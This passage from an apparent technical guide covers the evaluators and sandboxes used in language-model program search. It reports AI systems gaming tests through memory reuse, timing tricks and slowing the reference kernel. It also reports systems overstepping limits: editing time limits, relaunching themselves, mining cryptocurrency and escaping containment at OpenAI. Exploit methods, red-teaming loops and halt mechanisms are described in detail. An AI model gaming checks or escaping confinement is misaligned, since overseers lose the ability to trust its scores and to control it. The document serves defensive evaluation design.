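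Soon the area under AlphaEvolve's lines was smaller than the area under the true curve, which mathematicians had already determined. The curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on one arc passes below it. For example, the lowest possible triangle density is 0 at an edge density of 1/2 and 2/9 at an edge density of 2/3. Halfway between these edge densities, the straight line gives 0.111, but no graph with that edge density can have a triangle density below 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

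The corrected score relied on the facts that the lowest triangle density never falls as the edge density rises, and that it rises at most three times as fast. From each point, the evaluator now drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. In the example, this gives 0.222 at the halfway point. That is too high, but the error now counts against the candidate, and the search can reduce it only by finding good graphs in between. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

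Georgiev and colleagues caught this mistake quickly because they knew the answer. On an open problem, an area slightly below the previous record would have looked like a discovery. Running a new evaluator on a solved problem of the same type first is therefore worthwhile, to check whether the search beats the proven optimum.

Another way to close such gaps is to allow only candidates that the evaluator can measure exactly. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The search always ended with highly irregular functions that exploited errors in these estimates to get impossibly high scores. The researchers write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step widths, whose integrals are simple sums.

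A search can also exploit rounding errors, which arise because computers normally store numbers to a limited number of digits. When AlphaEvolve looked for seven cylinders that all touch one another, it could have exploited these errors by proposing nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator required all the contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. For another problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded with a slower one that calculated in exact fractions. A search can use the fast evaluator for every candidate and the exact one for each new best candidate. If it uses the exact one only at the end, most of the population may by then be descended from a candidate that exploited rounding errors.

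When the goal is to make an object as large as possible, the evaluator can also report a guaranteed minimum size instead of an estimate. One task was to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two corners in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of operations, so Georgiev and colleagues instead divided space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way through. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81, which is still larger than the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

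An evaluator that contains a language model can leak in a different way. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by putting simple questions to a cheap language model that had the function in its prompt. The model had instructions never to reveal the function, but some programs phrased their questions so that it began its answer by restating it. The best programs became those that got the model to do this fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted any other answer as "yes". This stopped the leak, though the model still got many answers wrong.

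### Missing answers

Evaluators can also score candidates wrongly when they produce no result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind, where researchers were testing classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve to find better ways of disguising such requests. In early runs, it sometimes produced requests so long that they crashed the servers running the language model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so these candidates scored well. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure.

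Leaving missing results out of the average can reward a candidate for crashing. Suppose a candidate solves four of ten test cases, for a score of 40%. A mutation that makes it crash on the other six would raise its score to 100%, because only the four solved cases would count. Scoring a failure as zero isn't always safe either. In Feldt's problem, zero force was the best possible result, so a failed calculation should have received a score at least as bad as the worst in the population.

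Many programming languages have a value, NaN ("not a number"), for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than a number returns false. An evaluator that rejects a candidate if its error is greater than 0.01 will therefore accept one whose error is NaN. The evaluator should instead accept a candidate only if its error is at most 0.01.

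Sometimes a candidate makes another program fail. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss for them. Lehman and colleagues recount this case and another in which the program-repair system GenProg ran under a limit on processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. An evaluator should therefore cancel any match in which the opponent crashes, and limit elapsed time as well as processor time.

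If the evaluator counts every error as a failure, it will sometimes reject a good candidate because of a network or hardware fault. It can retry once or twice before recording a failure. It should also log how many errors each candidate causes, so that people can inspect any lineage whose error count rises along with its score.

### GPU kernels

A *kernel* is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). One of the best-known failures of a language-model search occurred with kernels, even though they seem ideal for automated search. The evaluator can usually compare a kernel's outputs with those of a trusted version, and the score is the running time.

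In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system in which language models wrote kernels in CUDA, the programming language for Nvidia's GPUs. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside programmers ran the published kernels and found that one with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It also reported exploits in some of the benchmark's tasks and strengthened the evaluator. Later that year it released robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

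The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark from Stanford University. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the university's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists four common exploits.

- *No new kernel.* The program calls an existing library function, which gives the right answer but avoids the task.
- *An unused kernel.* The program contains a CUDA kernel but never runs it, and gets its answer from simpler code or a library.
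- *Memory reuse.* The kernel does nothing, but the evaluator looks for its output in memory that still holds the correct answer from the trusted version.
- *Wrong timing.* The clock stops before the GPU has finished, or measures one queue of work while the kernel runs in another.

A candidate can pass the comparison by reusing memory that still holds the correct answer. The evaluator runs the trusted version, stores its answer in a block of memory, and then releases the block without erasing it. When the candidate allocates the same amount of memory for its own output, it gets that block with the answer still inside. It can then return the block without computing anything and pass in almost no time. The evaluator can prevent this by filling the block with meaningless numbers before the candidate starts, or by running the two versions in separate processes.

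The timing exploit is possible because a GPU works independently of the main processor. The main program launches a kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the evaluator stops the clock at that point, it measures only the time taken to launch the kernel. The evaluator must wait until every queue on the GPU is empty before it stops the clock.

Some of the benchmark's tasks were faulty too. One calculation was the mean of a *softmax*, a function that turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that sum to 1. Their mean is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can return this constant without reading its input. In other tasks, the outputs were about as small as the error the evaluator allowed, so wrong answers could pass. Filters designed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks for these and similar reasons. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired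 the tasks where it could and replaced a few.

The laboratory also made many of the tasks larger. Starting a kernel takes a short, fixed time, which makes up most of the measured time if the operation is very brief. An operation that sets negative numbers to zero had taken 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.010 of that was starting time, a kernel that did the work twice as fast would have cut the total by only 12%. The larger version takes 6.97 milliseconds, so real improvements show up clearly in the total.

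The update also added an option to draw test inputs from several random distributions, including some with occasional extreme values and some with only positive values. Tests that use a single bell-shaped distribution, which is still the default, can miss numerical errors. The laboratory does not consider its automatic checks sufficient. It reports that whenever it blocks known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It recommends carefully inspecting any program with a high score.

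### Impossible running times

Checking for impossibly short running times can expose an exploit that nobody has guessed. A GPU can perform only so many operations per second, so a correct kernel has a minimum running time. If a measured time is below that minimum, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel hasn't done the work.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works this out for two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. The total is 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. The chip's peak rate for such numbers is about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least

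137 × 10⁹ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00014 seconds, or 0.14 milliseconds.

The GPU must also read both matrices and write the result, which means moving 3 × 4096² numbers of two bytes each, or about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes 0.03 milliseconds. The GPU can move data while it does the arithmetic, so the minimum is the larger of the two times, 0.14 milliseconds. Real kernels take longer because they never use the chip perfectly, so even a time close to the minimum is a reason to investigate.

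The calculation assumes the standard method of multiplication. Strassen's method, known since 1969, replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. Using it once would lower the limit to about 0.12 milliseconds, ignoring some extra additions. AlphaEvolve has found a method with fewer multiplications, so a search for algorithms might legitimately beat the 0.14-millisecond limit. A candidate that beats it should not become a parent until someone has explained the result, but the time alone doesn't prove that the candidate is an exploit.

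The check also misses exploits that leave the candidate's own time plausible. KernelBench calculates the speed-up as the trusted version's time divided by the candidate's time, so a candidate can raise this ratio by slowing down the trusted version. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a language model wrote a program that found the trusted version in the computer's memory and made it perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The reported speed-up was 93,862 times. To prevent this, the evaluator can time the trusted version once, before any candidate runs, and store the result where candidates can't reach it.

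### Checks to run on every candidate

Google Cloud publishes a checklist of safeguards for AlphaEvolve users. The evaluator should search the evolved code for commands that give access to the operating system or let a program inspect and rewrite itself, and return no score if it finds any. It should check that the code outside the marked section is unchanged. It should run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs. It should also check the running time, since a program that finishes within microseconds has probably stored the answer. The scoring code should be in a separate file that the language model can't see. After the run, the user should test the winning programs on data the search has not used.

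Each of these checks lets some exploits through, as do the others described above.

| Check | Stops | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count errors and missing answers as failures | requests that crash the server | wrong answers in a valid format |
| Vary the inputs | stored answers to known tests | kernels that reuse the correct answer's memory |
| Hide the scoring code | edits aimed at a particular line of it | flaws that mutation finds by trial and error |
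| Run twice on the same input | scores that depend on a lucky random choice | any exploit that works every time |
| Reject impossible times | kernels that do nothing | a slowed trusted version |

Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that the evaluator always generates the same test inputs. This makes scores comparable and removes some of their noise, but it also lets the search adapt to those inputs over time. The evaluator can use one fixed set for all candidates and then test each new best candidate on fresh inputs.

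The evidence on hiding the scoring code is mixed. Sims's creatures exploited the simulator even though they evolved by blind mutation, which can't read code. Zhong and colleagues found that language models could cheat on many tasks without seeing the tests. But in 49 attempts at the KernelBench task in which one program had slowed the trusted version, no model without access to the scoring code used that trick. Models with access used it twice. Hiding the code evidently makes some exploits rarer, but the evaluator needs to be sound even if the model infers how it works.

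The order of the checks affects the total computing time. A search for forbidden commands takes almost no time and can come first. Running a candidate twice doubles the time spent on evaluation, the slowest step, so when evaluation is slow it may be better to repeat only the runs of candidates that would otherwise enter the top few. The second run should start in a fresh process, since a program could otherwise store its first answer and return it again.

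### Attacking the evaluator with language models

Handwritten checks mainly stop exploits that people have already imagined. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for others. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which AI agents type commands into a computer. Three leading models tried to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models cheated on it in several unrelated ways, so blocking one would have left the others. For example, they replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

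Zhong and colleagues then built a procedure that they call a *hacker-fixer loop*, with three language-model agents.

1. The *hacker* gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task. If all of them fail, the loop ends.
2. The *fixer* studies a successful attack and changes a copy of the evaluator to block it.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the change becomes permanent. If it fails, the loop discards the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

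The loop repeats up to ten times. Letting the hacker read the evaluator's code and letting fixers working on different tasks share their repairs made it more effective. All the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. Zhong and colleagues then had stronger models attack the finished evaluators, either with no hints or with descriptions of exploits that other people had published. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

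| Benchmark | Attacker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

The difference between the benchmarks probably comes from how much their tasks have in common. All the KernelBench tasks in this experiment use the same evaluator, so a repair for one works for all. In the first task's final evaluator, every new line came from fixers working on other tasks. Terminal Bench has different tests for every task, so a repair to one often doesn't help with the next. A search for algorithms typically scores all its candidates with one evaluator, which makes it more like KernelBench.

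An evaluator can still have exploitable flaws after every test attack has failed. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. After 100 failed attacks, the bound is 3%, and a run with 10,000 candidates gives a rare exploit many chances to appear. Most mutations in an ordinary run are not deliberate attacks, which lowers the risk. Unlike a single attack, however, a search can build on a candidate that gains only slightly from a flaw. The KernelBench results in the table are also limited to one task, multiplying square matrices.

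The loop can also make an evaluator too strict. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. This solution didn't use a standard PyTorch function for compiling CUDA code from within Python, so it still passed after a fixer blocked that function along with the real exploits. The evaluator would have rejected a legitimate candidate that used the function. This kind of mistake is hard to notice in an unattended run, because the search turns to other approaches. Before the run, the experimenter should test the repaired evaluator on several correct solutions that work in different ways, and read the list of what it now forbids.

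## Confining the programs that the search produces

The evaluator has to run each candidate program to score it. Unless restricted, a program has the same rights as the user who started it, so it can usually delete that user's files, start other programs, fill the memory and open network connections. Random mutation can produce any of these actions. The restrictions on a candidate are called its *sandbox*, and they have to protect the evaluator and the other candidates as well as the outside world.

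### Files

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with the program-repair system GenProg in which the evaluator compared each candidate's output with target output stored in text files. A smaller difference meant a higher fitness. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although the programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran. The test gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so that candidate and all its peers received one.

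A programmer can easily write a test with this fault. For example, a test that compares two files line by line and adds up the differences gives a total of zero when there are no lines to compare.

An ordinary exploit raises one candidate's score and then has to spread through its descendants. Deleting the files gave every program a perfect score, including programs that contained no exploit, so selection could not choose between them. The files would also have stayed missing if selection had dropped the program that deleted them.

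The experimenters could have prevented this by storing the targets where the candidate couldn't access them. The candidate would write its output and exit, and a separate process would then compare the output with the targets. Making the files read-only would stop the deletion, but a candidate that can read the targets can copy them. The evaluator should count a missing output as the candidate's failure, but it should stop the whole run if a target is missing. If it counted a missing target as a failure too, every later candidate would also fail.

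After collecting a candidate's output, the evaluator should erase everything else the candidate wrote. Otherwise, stored answers or damaged files remain for the next candidate, much as the correct answer remained in GPU memory for some kernels.

Even reading a candidate program's output can be dangerous. Files in Python's *pickle* format, for instance, can contain instructions that run when another program loads them, so an evaluator that accepts pickle files may run a candidate's code outside the sandbox. Plain numbers or text of limited length are safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger isolation both for code that models write and for software that could be compromised while processing their outputs.

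When a coding agent acts as the mutation operator, the experimenter has to confine the agent as well as the candidate program. Vesper's agents read files, run tests and correct errors before they submit a program. They work in parallel and have unrestricted access to the files in their workspace. Ishibashi and colleagues give each agent its own *worktree*, a separate working folder created by the version-control program Git. Worktrees share the project's stored history, so they need less disk space than full copies and take less time to set up.

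This arrangement stops agents from overwriting one another's files by accident. But a worktree is only a folder, and it doesn't restrict where on the disk a program can read or write. Vesper's starting project also contains the evaluation code, and its agents can query the database of earlier programs and scores. Anyone who copies the design should score candidates with a clean copy of the evaluator from outside the worktree and give the agents read-only access to the database.

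### Time, memory and processes

A limit covers only the quantity it measures. GenProg's sleeping programs stayed within their limit on processor time, but a sleeping program still keeps its worker from testing the next candidate. Suppose 100 workers each test one candidate at a time, an ordinary test takes 10 seconds, and 1% of candidates sleep forever. A worker gets stuck after about 17 minutes on average, and after an hour about 97 of the 100 are stuck. With a limit of 60 seconds of elapsed time, the average test would take 10.5 seconds and the search would continue.

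The five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents with a very distant move used up their memory rather than its own. The player was a neural network, and the exponential activation function in its output units let it specify such distant squares. An opponent that stores every square of a board a million squares wide and a million high, at one byte per square, needs a terabyte of memory. A memory limit on the evolved player would not have helped, because specifying a distant square takes hardly any memory. The referee could instead have rejected any move more than, say, 100 squares from the nearest piece. Other evaluators need a similar limit on the size of anything a candidate passes to another program. Such a limit would have stopped the overlong requests that crashed Google DeepMind's language-model servers.

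A language model may also try to change the limit itself. In August 2024 Sakana AI, which later built the AI CUDA Engineer, released the AI Scientist, a system in which language models proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and described the results in a paper. Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *The AI Scientist* that when experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it wrote code that relaunched the system, and the number of Python processes grew until someone intervened. In another it saved a copy of the model after every training step, using nearly a terabyte of storage.

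A candidate can't extend its time by editing code if a separate process outside the sandbox tracks the time and stops the candidate. Relaunching needs a different remedy, because a limit on each process applies to every new copy separately. If each process may use 1 gigabyte, 500 copies can use 500 gigabytes. The limit must cover the candidate and everything it starts. Linux *control groups* do this by capping the total memory, processor use and number of processes for a whole group of programs.

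Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system had minimal sandboxing. They recommend running it in a *container*, which gives programs a separate view of the computer's files and processes. They also recommend limiting its storage and blocking internet access, except to the database it uses to look up scientific papers.

### Programs that use their neighbours

Candidates can also interfere with one another. The best-known example comes from Tierra, a system designed to allow this, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is open-ended and has no fitness function, and all its self-copying programs share one block of memory. A program can write only to its own part of the memory and the space for its offspring, but it can read and run instructions anywhere in the block.

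Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They were quicker to copy because they were shorter, but they couldn't reproduce without hosts nearby. Some programs later evolved the ability to use a parasite's processor time to make copies of themselves.

None of these programs could spread to other computers, because Ray had written the first one for a computer simulated in software, and its instructions were just data to any real machine. As Ray intended, this *virtual machine* contained the programs without separating them from one another.

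In a search for algorithms, scores would be unreliable if candidates could call each other's functions, because a candidate would get credit for work it can't do alone. This can happen when an evaluator loads many candidates into one process to save time. The experimenter can check for it by running the best program by itself on a clean machine.

A restricted instruction set can confine programs strongly. None of AutoML-Zero's mathematical operations opens a file or a network connection, so no sequence of mutations can produce a program that does. AlphaEvolve's candidate programs can use any programming language, so the operating system has to confine them.

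### Removing a tool does not enforce a rule

Experimenters sometimes try to prevent an action by disabling the part that normally performs it. Ecarlat and colleagues used the MAP-Elites algorithm to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. The arm could normally grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, which should have left the arm able only to push the box clumsily.

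Lehman and colleagues recount that the search found a way to force open a robot arm's disabled gripper. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, moved the gripper closer and swept it quickly across the table. The impact drove the fingers apart, and they closed firmly on the box. The arm could then move the box to a wide range of positions. Disabling the gripper had removed one way of opening it, but no rule required it to stay closed. The evaluator could have enforced such a rule by rejecting any trial in which the fingers moved apart.

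Walls in the video game NERO failed in a comparable way during development. Players put walls around evolving robots to teach the robots to walk around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine.

In software, the usual equivalent of disabling the gripper is a list of forbidden commands, like the one in Google Cloud's checklist. A program may get the same result as a forbidden command by using a library that the list doesn't mention. But if the machine has no network connection, the program can't open one, whichever command it tries. The list is still useful because a match gives the experimenter a reason to inspect that program's lineage.

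### Sandboxes in recent systems

FunSearch limits the time and memory its programs can use and discards those that exceed the limits. But the code Google DeepMind published has no working sandbox, and it stops with an error unless the user provides one for running untrusted code. Before starting a long run, AlphaEvolve's users should check which files and network connections a candidate program can reach from their evaluation function.

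The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents that modify their own Python code. It runs every agent in an isolated sandbox with a strict time limit and keeps an archive from which people can trace each change through an agent's lineage. The sandbox protects the host computer, but it did not stop one agent from removing markers that a check relied on, because the agent could edit that part of its code.

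Isolation slows a search more when each test is short. If a new container takes half a second to start, it adds 0.04% to the running time of a FunSearch candidate that runs for the full 20 minutes. AutoML-Zero tested at least 2,000 programs per second on each processor core, and starting such a container for each program would reduce that to fewer than two per second.

When tests are this short, the experimenter can run a batch of candidates in one container and retest the best few separately. If a candidate inflates the scores of others in its batch, it misleads the search only until the retest. Lowering their scores does more lasting harm, because good programs may then never be retested.

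### The network

Few candidates need a network connection while the evaluator is scoring them, but the machine often has one for another purpose, such as downloading software libraries. Two companies' experiences with language-model agents show what can happen. Both cases involved reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search, but in them many programs also ran without anyone reading them first.

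*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from Alibaba, describes an incident during the training of ROME, a language model that uses tools and runs code. The company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations returned at irregular times in several runs. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining, although its tasks required neither.

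The first warning came from the security system, and nothing in the training curves had indicated a problem. An experimenter can prepare to investigate such a warning by logging when each candidate starts and stops, on the same clock as the firewall. If 100 candidates run at once, the time of an alert alone won't identify the responsible one, but giving each sandbox its own network address will.

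OpenAI had more serious failures in 2026. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests, and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the jobs one by one. By August it was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing access rights. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

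In another failure on September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). While working on a training task that involved searching for information, it sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and that the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

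OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated. It added blocks in two independent layers, so that a single wrong setting should no longer break the confinement. It did not resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

In the same batch of disclosures, a model published a researcher's access token for the code-sharing site GitHub while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Such a token works like a password. Neither a candidate nor the agent that writes it should be able to read access tokens, even if the sandbox currently has no connection for sending them out.

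### Offline training and a faster halt

In November, OpenAI set out its revised approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models, called frontier models, without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three barriers around the research systems. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and an outer boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

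OpenAI gives several reasons for being stricter with models in research than after release. Models in research have not finished their safety training, and they can run in much larger set-ups, such as 10,000 agents working together on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Nobody reviews each action in an unattended program search either. Long runs add to the danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company used a long-running model itself, the model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

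To stop jobs faster, the company built a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The job asks the language model for its next piece of output.
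3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. The halt works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, which engineers call *failing closed*.

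A search that scores ten candidates per second can score 90,000 in two and a half hours and 350 in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program orders the halt. Under OpenAI's August rules, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A program with a working connection can send a file out in seconds, so a fast halt can't replace the network barrier.

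Refusing requests to the language model prevents new mutations, but candidates that are already running may continue without it. Halting a program search therefore also requires ending every running sandbox. A small research group can do this by giving each worker permission to run for only 30 seconds at a time. If the permission isn't renewed, the worker ends its candidate and stops, so the search also halts if the central controller crashes.

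According to the August document, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, though this varies widely between jobs. The document also says that the tighter security was very costly and caused long delays to research. An ordinary program search can usually adopt the main limits with less overhead, because its candidate programs need so little from outside. The table lists those limits and their drawbacks.

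| Resource | Limit | Who or what enforces it | Cost in speed or usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | read-only inputs, one temporary folder, no access to the targets | operating system or container | time to set up and erase the folder |
| Elapsed time | a fixed maximum for each test | a timer outside the sandbox | loses good programs that are slow |
| Memory and processes | one total for the candidate and everything it starts | control group | excludes programs that use more memory to save time |
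| Storage | a fixed quota | operating system | fewer saved intermediate results |
| Size of output | a maximum length and a plain format | evaluator | rejects some large but valid answers |
| Other candidates | a separate container for each, with nothing left over | evaluator | start-up time, and repeated calculations |
| Network | no connection while a candidate runs | virtual machine and outer firewall | the experimenter must install libraries and data beforehand |
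| Passwords and tokens | none inside the sandbox | the person who sets up the run | agents can't fetch private data themselves |
| Language-model requests | permission that expires unless renewed | software that runs the model | a fault in the controller stops the whole search |

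## Separating real gains from luck and overfitting

The winning score can be too high even when the evaluator measures the right thing, contains no faults and runs in a secure sandbox. Many evaluators give the same candidate a different score each time, because they train a model from a random starting point, time a program on a shared machine or draw new test cases. A search keeps the highest scores, so it tends to keep lucky ones. It may also find programs that do well on the evaluator's particular tests but worse on others, a problem called *overfitting*. To detect either problem, the experimenter needs both the *visible score*, which the search optimises, and a *held-out score* from tests the search never sees.

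### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose *N* candidates are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest score is then too high on average, even though each candidate's score is right on average. Let *M* be the largest of the *N* noise values *X*ᵢ. Its average E[*M*] has a simple upper bound.

1. For any positive number *t*, e^(*tM*) is one of the terms e^(*tX*ᵢ), so it can't exceed their sum.
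2. For this kind of noise, each term averages e^(*t*²σ²/2). The average of e^(*tM*) is therefore at most *N* e^(*t*²σ²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e^(*t* E[*M*]) can't exceed the average of e^(*tM*).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives E[*M*] ≤ (ln *N*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *N*)/σ, which gives

E[*M*] ≤ σ√(2 ln *N*).

| Equally good candidates | Upper bound | Expected excess, one score each | Expected excess, average of five scores each |
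|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ | 0.7σ |
| 100 | 3.0σ | 2.5σ | 1.1σ |
| 2,500 | 4.0σ | 3.5σ | 1.6σ |
| 10,000 | 4.3σ | 3.9σ | 1.7σ |

If σ is one percentage point and 2,500 designs all have a true accuracy of 80%, the search will report a best accuracy of about 83.5%. The first ten designs account for about 1.5 points of that excess, and the other 2,490 add only about 2 more. Luck alone can therefore make the best score rise quickly at first and then more slowly, much as it would in a successful search.

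Averaging five scores per candidate divides the noise by √5, but it takes five times as much computing. With a fixed budget, the search could test 500 candidates five times each instead of 2,500 once each. The expected excess would then be about 1.4σ.

Real differences in quality among candidates reduce the problem but don't remove it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates to correct for this. If true qualities also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the best guess of a candidate's real lead over the average is its measured lead times τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Half the measured lead is luck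 when τ equals σ, and nearly all of it is luck when most candidates are near-copies of one another, because τ is then small.

Scoring the winner again gives an unbiased result, because the luck in the first score doesn't carry over to the second. Many searches instead keep the first score for as long as the program stays in the store. A program whose first score was 3.5σ too high by luck can then block real improvements, since a candidate that is truly better by 2σ has only a 7% chance of beating it. It helps to rescore the top few programs regularly and rank them by the average of all their scores.

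### Google DeepMind's search for better probes

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve classifiers that detect disguised requests. These classifiers, called *probes*, are small models that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The search started from an existing design, the attention probe, which combines evidence from the whole text in a weighted average. A single run tested about 2,500 designs. Training a probe starts from a random point set by a number called the *seed*, so the same design can score differently with different seeds.

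The researchers report that the run closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. In their main comparison, which weights the types of error differently, test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. The error that the search was optimising dropped sharply early in the run, which they believe was due to lucky seeds. The gains on test data were smaller than the gains in that optimised error.

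They addressed this by having the evaluator train each design from several seeds. To decide whether to use more computing for this, they also tried simulating a simplified AlphaEvolve run, with assumed distributions for the real improvements and the noise. Such a simulation takes almost no computing, so anyone planning a long run can do one beforehand.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained each design from 100 seeds, chose the best seed on one set of data and measured it on another. When they resampled these results, the evolved design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time. It performed about as well as a probe they had designed by hand.

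Most of the gain came from long texts, where the attention probe missed 88% of the hidden attacks and the evolved probe missed 5%. The evolved probe did worse on a set of known tricks for disguising requests, missing 11% compared with the attention probe's 2%. The search's score also included some long-text data that the main comparison uses only for evaluation, so the long-text result is not a clean held-out test.

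Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected their results much, since the evolved design also performed well on a different model and different data. But its median result there was practically the same as the attention probe's, and those data did not test whether performance carries over from short to long texts. A better reason to believe the gain is that it has a plausible explanation. The evolved probe uses the strongest signals in the text instead of averaging, so a long harmless passage can't dilute a short attack. The hand-designed probe uses a similar idea and also did well on long texts.

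### Patterns in the tests

Repeated scoring doesn't help if candidates can use a pattern in the tests instead of doing the task. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studied neural networks that learn new skills without losing old ones. As Lehman and colleagues recount, each network encountered a series of objects and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The experimenters randomized which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution couldn't build in the answers and the networks had to learn them.

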